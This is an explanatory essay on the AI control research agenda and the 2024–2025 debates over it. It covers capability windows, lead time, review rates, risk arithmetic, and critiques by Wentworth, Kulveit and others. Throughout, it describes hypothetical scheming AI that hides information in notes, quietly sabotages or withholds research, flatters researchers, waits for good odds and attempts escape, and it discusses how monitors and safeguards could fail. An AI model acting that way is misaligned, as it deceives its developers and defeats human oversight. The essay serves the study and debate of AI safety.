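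They were somewhat reassured by human organisations, where people hand over projects through notes and conversations without reading each other's minds. Filan replied that in a company, humans both inspect and use the notes, whereas here a human would have to judge the meaning of a note written by one AI for another. Greenblatt answered that the inspector does not need to follow all of the AI's reasoning, only to establish that a text about one subject is not carrying much information about a completely different one.

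This forecast about how companies will choose to build AI is fragile, because hidden reasoning might work better. The founders thought companies were somewhat less likely to rely heavily on hidden reasoning if transformatively useful AI came soon. An early arrival would therefore make AI easier to control in this respect, but leave everyone less time to prepare.

### Models that can be trusted

The founders described their confidence that GPT-4 was not scheming as a central assumption. They would have been much more pessimistic about control if they had believed that every model smarter than GPT-3 was carefully colluding against people, because a company would then have had little except its own staff to check its AI. They thought it was pretty obvious that GPT-4 was not scheming, but wanted more research on the question because so much depended on it.

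Unlike most of the other premises, this one was a judgement about an existing model. But it came with a forecast that models weak enough to trust would also be strong enough to help check the first transformatively useful AI.

A developer that distrusts a harmless model loses a useful checker, but one that trusts a scheming model puts an accomplice in charge of checking. The founders preferred to risk losing a useful checker.

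### How much safety control would buy

Greenblatt and Shlegeris called their approach "fundamentally limited" because it judges a model by what it can do and makes almost no use of its internals. Even within the window, they did not expect control to make AI safe by ordinary standards. Their warning that a measured risk below 1% might really be 5% to 20% applies only if the AI is scheming, so the total risk also depends on how likely scheming is. If that chance is 10%, and control reduces the risk from a scheming AI to 10%, the total risk is 1%.

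The chance of scheming could be higher. *Catching AIs red-handed*, a companion essay Redwood Research published shortly before the main one, uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 25% in an example. Combined with the founders' range, that estimate would give a total risk of about 1% to 5%. Greenblatt told Filan that if companies used control and had seen no sign that their models were badly misaligned, the existential risk over the whole period would probably be more like 5% than 1%. He called this "a pretty big number in some sense", though far better than doing nothing.

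The founders could think of ways to show that the risk was much lower under very pessimistic assumptions about what a model might do. They expected to be able to show this for earlier, weaker AI, but not for AI that was transformatively useful.

A window for control justifies research only if control at some important level of capability is hard enough to need research and easy enough for research to help. If supervision and ordinary computer security are enough at every important level, a company can just apply them. If no realistic effort would work at any of those levels, researchers should spend their time on something else. Redwood Research was betting that a level between these extremes exists, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris were fairly confident in this bet. If forced to choose, they would have assigned a company's more competent team to control and its weaker team to preventing scheming,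 at least for risks over the next eight years.

### How long the window would last

The founders thought that companies developing AI as fast as possible might cross the window in only 6 or 12 months, which was reasonably likely to be too short. They hoped companies would choose to go more slowly. They expected that, by default, 1 to 3 years would pass between a small number of leading developers reaching transformatively useful AI and other developers imposing a large risk on the world. That might be long enough if the leaders all kept their AI under control in the meantime.

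The 6 to 12 months is an estimate of how quickly a company could cross the window if it tried, while the 1 to 3 years is an estimate of how long the leaders could realistically stay inside it. The window's length therefore depends partly on politics. The founders hoped that governments and the public could be persuaded to accept the drawbacks of delay, and that the AI itself could help extend the delay, for example by making risks easier to demonstrate or agreements easier to enforce. They thought the world could wait decades for wildly superhuman AI while weaker systems solved its most urgent problems, so the main reason to hurry would be competition from others who were hurrying.

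But a company that stays inside the window gives up the help of more powerful AI. To show that this might not matter much, Greenblatt and Shlegeris used Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part took. Suppose a company needs 3 months to set up its safeguards. Suppose also that 30 years of research at the normal pace would take it to the point where AI had made all earlier human work on the problem obsolete. If AI speeds up the research by a factor s, the total time is:

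3 months + (30 years ÷ s)

At 30 times the normal speed, the research takes one year and the whole project takes 15 months. At 3,000 times, the research takes just under 4 days, but the company still has to spend 3 months on the safeguards. The same formula gives these results for other speeds:

| Speed-up of research | Time for 30 years of research | Total with 3 months of setup |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6 years | 6 years 3 months |
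| 10 times | 3 years | 3 years 3 months |
| 30 times | 1 year | 15 months |
| 100 times | about 3.6 months | about 6.6 months |
| 3,000 times | about 4 days | about 3 months and 4 days |

Going from 5 to 30 times normal speed saves five years. A further increase to 3,000 times saves less than one more year and requires AI that may be much more dangerous. The founders therefore concluded that there was little to gain from AI far beyond the transformatively useful level.

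The argument depends, however, on a speed-up of about 30 times and on the company being able to spare a year. The project would take 15 months, longer than a window of 6 to 12 months. Finishing within 12 months would require a speed-up of 40 times, and finishing within 6 months would require 120. With three years available, a speed-up of 11 times would be enough. A company one year ahead of a reckless competitor might reasonably feel that the extra 12 months matter a great deal, and be tempted to build the more dangerous AI.

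The example also assumes that AI can speed up all the research equally. Suppose a tenth of it cannot go any faster, perhaps because some experiments take a long time. That tenth would still take three years, so the total at 30 times speed would rise from 15 months to about four years and two months. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below three years and three months. This limit strengthens the case against building much more powerful AI, but the work would no longer fit into the delay the founders hoped for.

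The need to check the AI's work also limits how much it can speed up research. Greenblatt gave Filan an example in which people review 0.1% of the AI's work and spend as long on each piece as the AI did. The AI can then do at most about a thousand times as much work as the people could alone. By the same reasoning, people could review about 3% of the work at a speed-up of 30. Greenblatt and Shlegeris usually aimed for a speed-up of 30 to 100, which seems to leave plenty of room for review.

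The margin shrinks if reviewing work takes longer than doing it. In one of Greenblatt's examples, the AI spends two hours putting a flaw in one of a hundred places, and a reviewer needs an hour to check each place, so a full review takes 50 times as long as the sabotage. If all the work were like this, the limit of a thousand would fall to 20, which is below the speed required in the timing example. Greenblatt, however, thought that another AI could often point reviewers to the right place, and that review would usually take only somewhat longer than the original work. He based this on his experience of reviewing code, and said he did not hold the view very strongly.

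### Catching an AI in the act

Control only has to keep a scheming AI from causing a catastrophe until somebody catches it, so the founders counted a test as a success if the AI either did no catastrophic harm or got caught trying. They reasoned that catching a model in a serious attempt to escape or sabotage its developer would prove that something was badly wrong. Until then, a company has only arguments that its AI might be scheming, and people can easily dismiss those. They thought such proof would make a halt far more likely, lasting until researchers had a credible solution.

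Safety researchers often worry that people will have only one chance to get a dangerous AI right. Redwood Research noted that the AI is in a similar position, since one failed attempt could ruin its prospects. It may prefer to wait for an excellent opportunity, which may never come if the safeguards are good.

The risk depends heavily on what the company does after it catches an attempt. Suppose it catches 99% of attempts and the other 1% succeed. If it shuts the model down after the first catch, the chance of disaster is 1%. If it keeps running the model and learns nothing, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63%. The founders thought a company that kept going could learn a good deal from each attempt, which would lower the real figure, but they still called this a really scary position.

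They wanted companies to promise in advance to stop using any model they caught, and admitted that this might seem an absurdly weak request. They thought a promise was useful because many people would oppose a shutdown. Customers, for instance, might have contracts that penalise the company for any interruption.

Redwood Research thought a company that would stop using a model if it found evidence of scheming could still reasonably run it if the company considered scheming unlikely, say a 10% chance, or if its staff disagreed about the danger and accepted the plan as a compromise. A clear case of scheming might also make governments more willing to cooperate. Greenblatt told Filan that a company that caught its AI scheming should stop, tell the world, and let people decide carefully when to resume building powerful systems, though he added that this might be overly optimistic.

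Shlegeris later came to the same view. In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, he wrote that a company seemed "kind of unlikely" to stop using a model after catching it scheming. The company might decide, perhaps correctly, that it needed the model to reduce the danger from other developers' AI. He thought a reasonable company would at least announce what had happened, stop virtually all use of that model and any others as capable, and restart only if independent experts judged this the best way to reduce risk. He did not expect companies to be that responsible. Readers can compare that guess with how companies acted after real incidents in 2026.

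He traced the original assumption to "the innocent days of mid 2023", when he and his colleagues began work on control. They expected powerful AI to take longer, American politicians seemed interested in regulating it, and companies were talking half-seriously about having outsiders review their safety arguments before using a dangerous model. A company was supposed to use a model only if it had good arguments both that the model was aligned and that it was under control. Catching the model in an attack would refute the argument that it was aligned.

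Without a halt, the company has to keep control of an AI that it knows is working against it. Shlegeris estimated that the risk from continuing, with mostly the same safeguards and whatever the company had learned from the attempts it caught, would total one to five times the risk it had run before the first catch. He thought this made research on preventing scheming considerably more valuable. Control research gained less, because companies would have to rely on it for longer but could no longer assume that a catch would end the danger.

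## From 2024 to 2025: the dispute over how much risk lies inside the window

Many critics granted Redwood Research's claim that AI would pass through a capability window, but doubted that getting through it safely would save anyone. They expected much more capable AI to follow and thought it posed most of the danger. The dispute ran through 2024 and 2025, mostly on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers publish and criticise each other's work.

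### What controlled AI would be for

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised the difficulty soon after Redwood's essay came out, in a written dialogue with Greenblatt, *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* (2024). He accepted that control might get useful work out of a scheming AI and let people learn from the attempts they caught. But he didn't think this was enough for humanity to survive, since the safeguards would eventually fail as AI became more capable. Somebody would have to use the controlled AI to solve alignment for later systems, find a way to control much smarter ones, or make it easier for the world to agree to go slowly.

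Greenblatt agreed. His list of possibilities closely matched the ways to end reliance on control that he had described to Filan, including handoff and a long halt inside the window. During such a halt, developers would collect most of the benefits people wanted from AI and work with governments to stop anyone from building more powerful systems. He admitted that all these plans left some problems for later AI systems to solve.

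He left them because he thought that if people in 2024 could do something useful about AI beyond the window, later researchers with a great deal of AI labour could do it faster. The best use of the present was therefore to make sure those researchers could use their AI safely. One reader objected that later researchers would have only the tools that earlier ones had built. If James Watt and his contemporaries had been born a century later, the reader wrote, people would have started working out how to build steam engines a century later. This objection is a version of Ord's point about serial depth, and it has some force wherever the work can't be done in less time.

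Habryka said this argument for waiting was perhaps what frightened him most about control. He thought the extra AI labour might speed up the building of more powerful AI more than it sped up safety research, and that the people with the earliest access to it would have strong reasons to resist a slowdown. He saw the same reasoning in OpenAI's Superalignment plan. Greenblatt agreed that developers should plan in advance how they would use such AI and start on the same work themselves. He also thought it would be better to restrict AI scaling immediately, if that were politically possible.

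They also discussed whether a company could find out what its model could do. Another critic had argued around the same time that existing tests were far too crude for this, and that models might already have superhuman abilities nobody had thought to look for. Greenblatt answered that testers only have to find the abilities a model could draw on by itself, secretly and on the first try, rather than everything it could do with the best possible help. He estimated a 10% to 20% chance that early transformatively useful AI would have a dangerous ability of a kind people hadn't imagined.

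Habryka disagreed mostly about what happens after a company catches its AI scheming. He expected that a company might find clear cases and still have no way to get an AI that did more useful work. The evidence might help slow AI development through regulation, but he doubted it would be airtight, and he expected commercial pressure against slowing down. Researchers had already deliberately built models that looked like schemers, and he did not expect that to lead to drastic regulation. Greenblatt said more about the technical lessons of catching a scheming AI and had no strong view on how society would respond.

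They ran out of time before discussing what exactly people would do with the controlled AI and whether it would be enough, and agreed to leave that question for a later dialogue. Most of the criticism over the next year was about it.

### How many researchers should switch

In October 2024, Mark Xu argued in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* that a large part of the field should move to control. Xu himself worked mostly on ARC's theoretical agenda rather than control research.

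Xu argued that people should move between alignment and control until an extra unit of research in either field reduced the chance of catastrophe by the same amount. He guessed that this would split his readers almost evenly between the two fields, and that a reader then working on alignment had about a 45% chance of doing more good in control. These guesses are consistent if about nine in ten of his readers worked on alignment, since moving 45% of them to control would leave roughly half the readers in each field.

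His main reason was that control is easier to make progress on. Companies and governments already know a lot about protecting secrets from their own staff, and control researchers can assume a model has a certain level of ability and disloyalty without first settling what deception is or how likely it is. An experienced security professional could judge a control proposal, but alignment has no established profession that could do the same.

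Xu thought the field had neglected control because it was used to thinking about a "pivotal act", a single step by an aligned AI that makes the world safe. An AI taking such a step would need to be thoroughly aligned. Xu expected safety to come from many smaller contributions instead, some of which a partly aligned AI could make under good safeguards.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied that Xu was betting on alignment having no philosophically confusing parts. He thought controlled but unaligned AI could help with the parts of alignment that people can check, but progress would then stall on the rest. Meanwhile, companies would use the AI to work out how to control more powerful AI, so the situation would repeat and become more fragile each time. Better control would also make AI more profitable and a pause harder to achieve.

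Greenblatt did not expect the control research he favoured to have much commercial value. He granted that it might give companies an excuse to build more powerful AI, but thought they would otherwise find another. He also thought much useful alignment work was not held up by philosophical problems. He aimed for an AI that outperforms top human experts at everything, including conceptual work, and that people can trust to decide how to handle the next generation of AI. He thought it would be difficult but not impossible to reach this target with about 95% confidence, using experiments and huge amounts of AI labour. He added that going ahead with 95% confidence would be "objectively unreasonable", though notably better than doing nothing.

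In the same discussion, Greenblatt described three kinds of system that might do the useful work: AI about as smart as a decent software engineer that speeds up research tenfold, AI about as intelligent as top scientists that beats them at nearly everything, and AI slightly smarter than any human. He thought control was likely to be breaking down for the third kind, unless control turned out to be quite easy or companies did it very well. That puts the top of the window close to the level of the best people, and many possible AI systems would be above it.

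### Wentworth's case that most of the danger comes later

In January 2025, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that scheming by early AI accounts for a small part of the total risk, so control research does little to reduce that total. He did not claim that control was impossible.

He began with a deliberately simple model with two important stages of AI, an early transformative AI of roughly human ability and a superintelligence. He considered superintelligence extremely dangerous by default and thought nobody knew how to solve the technical problems of aligning it. The early AI matters mainly because people hope it will solve those problems. It can ruin that plan without attacking anybody, by giving its developers a wrong answer that they believe.

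Wentworth used the word "slop" for work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. He thought slop was especially dangerous here because it is hard to check whether a method for aligning superintelligence works, and testing one on a real superintelligence would risk everyone's life. In the scenario he considered most typical, a company asks its early AI for a way to align superintelligence and gets slop. The company's alignment team has spent its time on current models and doesn't understand the harder problem well enough to find the flaw, so the company goes ahead with the flawed method.

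He described several variations. The AI might flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for ideas they already liked. They might ask it to criticise its own proposal and get reassuring arguments with fatal loopholes, because it is much easier to find an argument that convinces a particular group of researchers than to find a solution. A big organisation might simplify a team's good method until it no longer works. Somebody might also examine the AI with good tools and conclude that it is not scheming, but that would not make its research correct.

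Slop is a separate problem from sabotage. Suppose an AI proposes 20 ways to align its successor, of which one would work. Reviewers accept a working proposal 90% of the time, but they also accept each bad one 20% of the time. On average they accept 0.9 good proposals and 3.8 bad ones, so an accepted proposal has only a 19% chance of working. Control can stop the AI from making proposals bad on purpose, but these 19 are bad because the problem is hard. More AI labour of the same kind wouldn't raise the 19% figure, since it would produce good and bad proposals in the same ratio. If reviewers accepted only 2% of bad proposals, however, it would rise to 70%.

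Wentworth considered the defence that control research might teach lessons useful for superintelligence. He noted that control researchers mostly don't claim this, and he doubted that lessons from experiments on current models would still apply after even fairly small changes in AI. His example was an AI whose chain of thought is so long that it resembles the written records of an entire society. Nobody could read it all, and a spot check would miss the context. Some passage would probably discuss deceiving people even if the system as a whole was well aligned. The words might also have little to do with what the system ends up doing, just as a charity can talk constantly about poverty and have a quite different effect.

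Adding more stages to the model did not change his conclusion. If several generations of AI come before superintelligence, each has to help make the next one safe and get it to do good work on later problems. If understanding fails at any stage, the plan could fail too, even without scheming.

In a footnote he said that many researchers put the chance of doom at 2% to 20% because they thought early AI had about that chance of scheming successfully. He found the range sensible for that one danger. A 10% chance of catastrophe is enormous by any ordinary standard, so his argument depends heavily on the claim that the danger from later AI is much larger.

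### The replies, and a debate that did not happen

Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. Preventing early scheming AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed robustly good to him, and he felt that sceptics had the burden of showing otherwise. He had not estimated the benefit in detail because it depended on complicated forecasts, such as whether an escaped AI would push developers into building a superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided.

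He also corrected the description of control, saying that the agenda includes getting useful research out of AI systems that are scheming, although most work so far had been about preventing sudden catastrophes, which are simpler to study. He was also keen on research into getting good work from AI that isn't scheming, but didn't count it as control. Excluding that research concedes a fair amount to Wentworth, since most of the slop Wentworth described comes from AI that isn't scheming.

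Shlegeris added that control techniques would probably reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though the term is vague. This is slightly at odds with Greenblatt's expectation, three months earlier, that control would probably be breaking down for AI slightly smarter than any human. They could both be right, since a safeguard can make a system less dangerous without making it safe enough to use.

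Wentworth's model has two stages: an early, weaker AGI and overwhelming superintelligence. Another commenter, who had discussed the argument with him at a workshop, found it useful to add a stage between them for AI as smart as the smartest humans. If safeguards reduce the risk even from that intermediate AI, control can address more of the total danger than the two-stage model suggests.

Another critic in the discussion argued that techniques for getting useful work out of AI would speed up progress toward superintelligence at least as much as progress on alignment, so alignment would never catch up unless somebody also arranged a pause. Shlegeris thought this objection applied to almost anything that gives developers more options at that stage. He said that control was a research direction and was not presented as "a complete game plan".

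The most direct answer to Wentworth seems to be one defender of control's argument that early AI does not have to solve the alignment of superintelligence if people can use it to produce trustworthy AI that is good enough to replace every human working on safety. Those systems could then take on the harder problem. One of the critics agreed that this made the prospects much better, but remained nervous about how people would decide that an AI deserved so much trust. The target is certainly easier, but a developer could still fool itself into thinking it had succeeded, and slop in the evidence for trusting an AI would be just as dangerous as slop in a theory of superintelligence.

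About eight months after his post, Wentworth explained why he had not answered Shlegeris. He felt that Shlegeris had accepted the limitations and then said, in effect, that scheming still seemed important. Wentworth expected scheming in early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expected the opposite. "We haven't had that debate", Wentworth wrote, adding that he did not mind because not every debate is worth having.

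This disagreement differs slightly from the one in the original post. Someone could believe that early AI will probably scheme and still agree with Wentworth that later AI is the greater danger. Someone else could think early scheming is unlikely and still favour control as a precaution that takes few resources. To judge the value of control research, both would also need to know how much each kind of research reduces the risk.

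### Putting numbers on it

A commenter on Wentworth's post tried to work this out by giving his two stages probabilities. The world survives only if it gets through both the early phase and the later one:

chance of survival = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

The commenter assumed an early risk of 10%, within the range Wentworth had called sensible, and a later risk of 99%. That gives a 0.9% chance of survival (0.9 × 0.01). The commenter then supposed that a billion dollars of control research would cut the early risk from 10% to 5%, and that a billion dollars of alignment research would cut the later risk from 99% to 98%. The control research would raise the chance of survival to 0.95%, and the alignment research would raise it to 1.8%.

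Although the cuts differ in size, each billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving the phase it goes to. Cutting the early risk from 10% to 5% raises the odds of survival from 9:1 to 19:1, and cutting the later risk from 99% to 98% raises them from 1:99 to 1:49.

The commenter concluded that the world should spend billions on both, because raising the chance of survival by even a twentieth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion dollars. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks control research is worthless, but it doesn't help someone decide where to put a single billion dollars or a career. By the commenter's numbers, a billion dollars spent on alignment research raises the chance of survival 18 times as much as a billion spent on control research. The model was meant as a reply to Wentworth, but it supports his ranking of alignment research above control research.

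Much of this comes from the assumption that the later risk is 99%. The commenter did not try other values. The calculations here and in the table are not the commenter's, and they all start with an early risk of 10%. If the later risk is 50%, survival starts at 45%. Halving the early risk raises it to 47.5%, while taking one percentage point off the later risk raises it to only 45.9%, so control looks better. But one point is a very small reduction in a 50% risk. If alignment research doubles the odds of surviving the later phase, as the commenter's rule implies, those odds go from even to 2 to 1 and overall survival rises to 60%. The table gives the results for other levels of later risk.

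| Later risk | Survival with no extra research | Control halves the early risk | Alignment takes one point off the later risk | Alignment doubles the odds of surviving the later phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 9% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 45.9% | 60% |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 72.9% | 80% |

The danger is the same in every column of the 50% row, so whether control comes out ahead there depends on how much one assumes a billion dollars of alignment research can achieve. Halving the early risk multiplies overall survival by 19/18, so alignment research does better only if it raises the chance of surviving the later phase by more than an eighteenth of its value. When that chance is 50%, it would have to rise by about 2.8 percentage points to break even, and nobody knows whether a billion dollars would achieve that.

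Xu's argument that control is more tractable therefore matters at least as much to the decision as Wentworth's argument about where the risk lies. If alignment research is so hard that more money barely changes the odds, control can be the better investment even when most of the danger comes later. If the two are about equally tractable by the commenter's rule, the money should go to whichever phase is more dangerous, and Wentworth is right.

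The model also treats the phases as separate, which neither side believes. Control's supporters hope that AI in the early phase will do research that lowers the later risk. They also fear that a scheming AI, if not controlled, will sabotage that research, which would raise the later risk even if it caused no catastrophe at the time. But success in the early phase might make people careless. If control halves the early risk but raises the later risk from 50% to 52.6%, the whole benefit disappears.

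### Whether control prevents useful warnings

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), Jan Kulveit suggested how control could add to the risk, though he called this mostly a guess about how things would play out. He thought control makes little difference if people are doing reasonably well at alignment, but if they are failing, it may prevent the moderately large accidents that would have alarmed them in time.

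Kulveit's premise is that the world is already hard for any single agent to take over. It isn't easy to overthrow the Chinese government, for example. He expected that in most cases where control would stop an unaligned AI, the rest of civilisation would otherwise have stopped it a little later, after some damage. That damage would be a warning shot. If a company stopped the AI internally, there would be no such warning, or perhaps only a bland statement that the safety systems worked as designed.

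He later compared control to a dam that holds back the floods expected every year, every five years and every ten. People feel safe and build houses next to the river, so when the fifty-year flood bursts the dam, the damage is worse than it would have been with no dam.

Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of danger was to avoid looking for it. He asked what kind of event Kulveit had in mind. It would have to be one that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong and useful response, and that carried little enough risk of catastrophe to be worth having. The best case he could think of was a fairly weak AI that escapes with less than a 1% chance of getting anywhere and does obvious damage because that happens to be its best strategy. He found this unlikely, because a competent schemer would rather sabotage work quietly or wait for better odds, so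 without control nobody would notice anything until it was too late.

One of Kulveit's examples was Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot, which alarmed many people outside AI companies in 2023 and even attracted users who wanted to set it free. He thought proper control measures would have prevented all of that. Greenblatt replied that almost any measure affecting the chatbot's behaviour would have prevented it, and that the episode had done little to motivate a response from society. Kulveit also pointed to aviation, where, by his account, governments acted on known problems only after people had died.

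Their deeper disagreement was about who would get evidence of misalignment. Greenblatt had written that control makes it more likely that "we" get such evidence. Kulveit asked whether "we" meant the public or one company's safety team. Greenblatt had meant the company. Kulveit did not expect a company to shut down its model after catching it in sabotage, and asked whether Greenblatt did. Shlegeris also came to think a shutdown was unlikely, which removes part of the original reason for expecting that catching a model would help.

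They also disagreed about what accidents to expect. Kulveit expected accidents to range fairly smoothly from small to very large, and thought control would prevent the small and medium ones but not the largest. Greenblatt expected few public accidents that kill people before AI has a realistic chance of taking over. If Greenblatt was right, control would suppress few useful warnings. Both could later cite the incidents of 2026 in support of their views.

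Some readers objected to the argument on moral grounds. One compared it to not building a dam because the people it protects might later build more houses, and thought it evil to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit answered that he was not asking anyone to create warning shots. Another reader asked whether he would also want companies to publish human-level AI for anyone to download, since that would surely produce plenty of incidents. Readers of Wentworth's post had already objected that alignment research also prevents alarming incidents. Kulveit thought alignment research was different because some of it might keep working on much more powerful AI.

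Kulveit's argument seems to depend more on disclosure than on control. If companies had to publish their evidence whenever they caught an AI attempting something serious, the public would get a warning without the damage. His worry is reasonable if companies can keep these incidents secret, though it still requires accidents large enough to alarm people and small enough to recover from. The argument also gives control researchers a reason to care about which incidents companies report, as well as which ones they catch.

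### Could AI inside the window do the work?

Wentworth, Dai and Habryka had all doubted that AI of roughly human ability would help much with the hardest parts of alignment. Joe Carlsmith examined this doubt in detail in April 2025. He called the capability window the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", and had earlier said in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that it was not clear that people would benefit from such a period, especially for long.

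*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) set the goal of building AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Following Jan Leike, Carlsmith called this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). It does not require a handoff, since people could still supervise the work. It also shouldn't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could build an alignment MVP first and have its help with the rest.

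He expected that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research at this level, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. So there would probably be a period before any disaster when somebody had AI capable of the work. The difficulty would be getting the AI to do that work well and safely, even if no AI was scheming.

Carlsmith divided research into three kinds by how people judge it. They can score some work with a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. They judge ordinary science by experiments and mathematics, and they can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. He thought humanity has a good record of telling good science from bad, but a much weaker one in philosophy or in predicting the future. Research on making AI more powerful has plenty of numerical measures. Alignment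 research has some, and much of it resembles ordinary science, but part of it is conceptual, including overall safety strategies and the arguments that a system is safe to use.

In the example with 20 proposals, reviewers would therefore be fairly unlikely to accept Wentworth's slop when it is an experiment they can repeat, and much more likely to accept it when it is a theory about a system nobody has built. Carlsmith agreed that reaching safe superintelligence would require this kind of conceptual work. But he was cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP could be built without major conceptual advances, and that a very large amount of the experimental work people were already doing might be enough.

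His plan was therefore to automate experimental alignment research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. Researchers could, for instance, hide recent results in string theory from an AI and see whether physicists who don't know the subject could recover them with its help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether people find more of them when they watch AI systems debate the question. They could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and so learn how far to trust it on problems they can't. An automated researcher could run thousands of such experiments and think of new ones.

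This partly answers Wentworth. Each test uses questions that somebody can eventually answer, and success on them may not carry over to questions where no answer is available. Wentworth's warning that people often fail to measure what they think they are measuring also applies to these experiments. But the plan gives early AI a job that people can check, and it would reduce the error rate that makes slop dangerous.

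Scheming makes automating alignment research harder, because reviewers who are good at finding honest mistakes may miss deliberate ones, and a schemer can hold back good ideas as well as offer bad ones. Carlsmith thought the first AI systems capable of this research might well not be schemers, particularly if they arrived soon and resembled current models, which he considered quite unlikely to be scheming. If they were schemers by default, researchers might be able to detect and prevent the scheming. Developers would have to get alignment research out of AI that was working against them only if both hopes failed. Carlsmith said that this prospect "should scare us".

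Control is designed for that last case, and Carlsmith thought it could work there for a limited purpose. Developers would have to check the output very thoroughly, stop the AI from withholding its best work, and close off its other chances to do harm. He was more hopeful about experimental research than conceptual research, because people can check it without trusting whoever did it. He wanted developers to rely on schemers as briefly as possible, mainly to find out how to rule out scheming so that they could stop relying on them.

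This makes control's goal narrower than solving alignment with captive AI, but more believable. It also means that ruling out scheming leaves much of the problem unsolved. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which developers build agents to do experimental alignment work and first confirm that the agents aren't scheming. Control was never meant to address the difficulties that remain in such a plan.

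Carlsmith had no clever solution for the practical obstacles to automating alignment research. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. Making AI good at any task also takes a lot of tedious work, which companies might not do, and they might give the research too little computing power or too few staff. Even with an excellent automated researcher, he thought that rushing the research while AI was rapidly improving itself would be extremely dangerous.

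A reader of the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay thought that research on more powerful AI might be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard safety researchers try. A company can measure its progress in building more powerful AI by its revenue, and can try again after a failed attempt. It can judge alignment only through people who may be wrong, and it may not get a second attempt. If research on more powerful AI is easier to automate, the AI that makes alignment research possible would speed up that other research even more, and developers would have to hold it back deliberately to give alignment research time to finish.

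## From 2025: plans that measure the window in months of lead time

If safety research can finish only when developers hold back their most capable AI, someone has to decide to do so, and competitors have to be far enough behind to allow the delay. In January 2024, Greenblatt and Shlegeris had mostly asked which capabilities a developer could control. From January 2025, they and others close to the agenda also planned around lead time, the time a leading developer can spend on safety before a competitor reaches the same capability. They asked how many months of lead time there would be and who would be willing to use them.

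### Schemers of different strengths

In Redwood Research's January 2025 essay *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris reconsidered what control researchers assume about the AI they guard against. They usually assume that the model always works against its developers, plans without leaving readable traces, coordinates with every other copy of itself and knows exactly which safeguards it faces. Safeguards that hold against such a model should also hold against one that lacks some of these abilities.

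He doubted that most of the danger came from models that fit all of the assumptions. He thought AI might well pass through three stages. Early schemers would fall short of the assumptions, perhaps because they were inconsistent or bad at coordinating. Later schemers would fit them, so control as Redwood designed it would suit this stage. Eventually, schemers would be far more powerful than either of these groups.

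The earliest catastrophe could come from a fairly clumsy schemer. A safeguard that is easy to implement might stop a clumsy schemer even if a perfect one would defeat it, and a researcher who plans only for perfect schemers would undervalue it. Shlegeris thought that about half of control research should keep the demanding assumptions. He also warned that training against scheming tends to remove the clumsy schemers and leave the competent ones. A company that sees less bad behaviour after such training may therefore have entered a more dangerous stage without noticing.

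Judging whether a model deserved to be called trusted also seemed messy to him, and he thought the concept would probably not be robust enough to use by the time control mattered. A year earlier, the founders had called their trust in GPT-4 a central assumption.

The demanding assumptions had originally appealed to him partly because they would make regulation simpler. If every developer had to make them, a government could set one clear safety standard instead of judging vague arguments about what a model could work out for itself. By 2025 he was less enthusiastic, because he had become more pessimistic about strong regulation, at least if AI surpassed top experts within four years, and because AI companies considered the standard too costly. If companies built AI surpassing human abilities within five years, he thought it more likely than not that none of the leading ones would follow a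 plan that clear evidence showed would keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year.

Shlegeris still preferred control to the stricter policy of never building a very capable model that might be misaligned, because control seemed much more achievable. But that argument is about politics, and if the political situation worsens, it also favours plans that require less than control does.

### Planning for a three-month delay

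Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, was working on such a plan at about the same time. In *What's the short timeline plan?* he imagined an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will do whatever he advises, as long as it doesn't delay the company by more than three months. He thought it plausible that an AI could replace a top researcher at such a company by 2027, and that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year later.

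Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. First, the company has to secure its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because safeguards achieve little if a thief or the model itself can copy the weights elsewhere. Second, it has to make sure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, isn't scheming successfully, either because it isn't scheming at all or because control prevents it from acting on its schemes. The company can then use this AI to make the next one safe.

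Unlike Shlegeris, who made conservative assumptions about AI, Hobbhahn made them about people. He assumed that safety research would produce no major breakthrough, that governments would agree no important treaty, and that developers would build AGI much as they built existing models. He allowed for one large change, the loss of readable reasoning. As long as people could read a model's chain of thought and it reflected the model's real reasons, he wanted close monitoring to be the main defence and control the backup. If either condition failed, control would become the main defence.

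He wanted companies to keep reasoning readable even if this made costs up to twice as high in ordinary use and up to five times as high where the stakes were greatest. He admitted that this fitted badly with the premise, since a company that won't wait longer than three months may not pay such costs either.

The amount of research Hobbhahn hoped for would also be hard to finish in time. In his default scenario, AI compresses 100 years of safety research into less than a year. An AI that works ten times as fast as people would do only ten years' worth in a year, and two and a half years' worth in three months. The company would need AI at least ten times faster than that, which might be harder to control. Hobbhahn didn't claim that his suggestions were sufficient, and compared the plan to putting brakes on a car as a minimum precaution.

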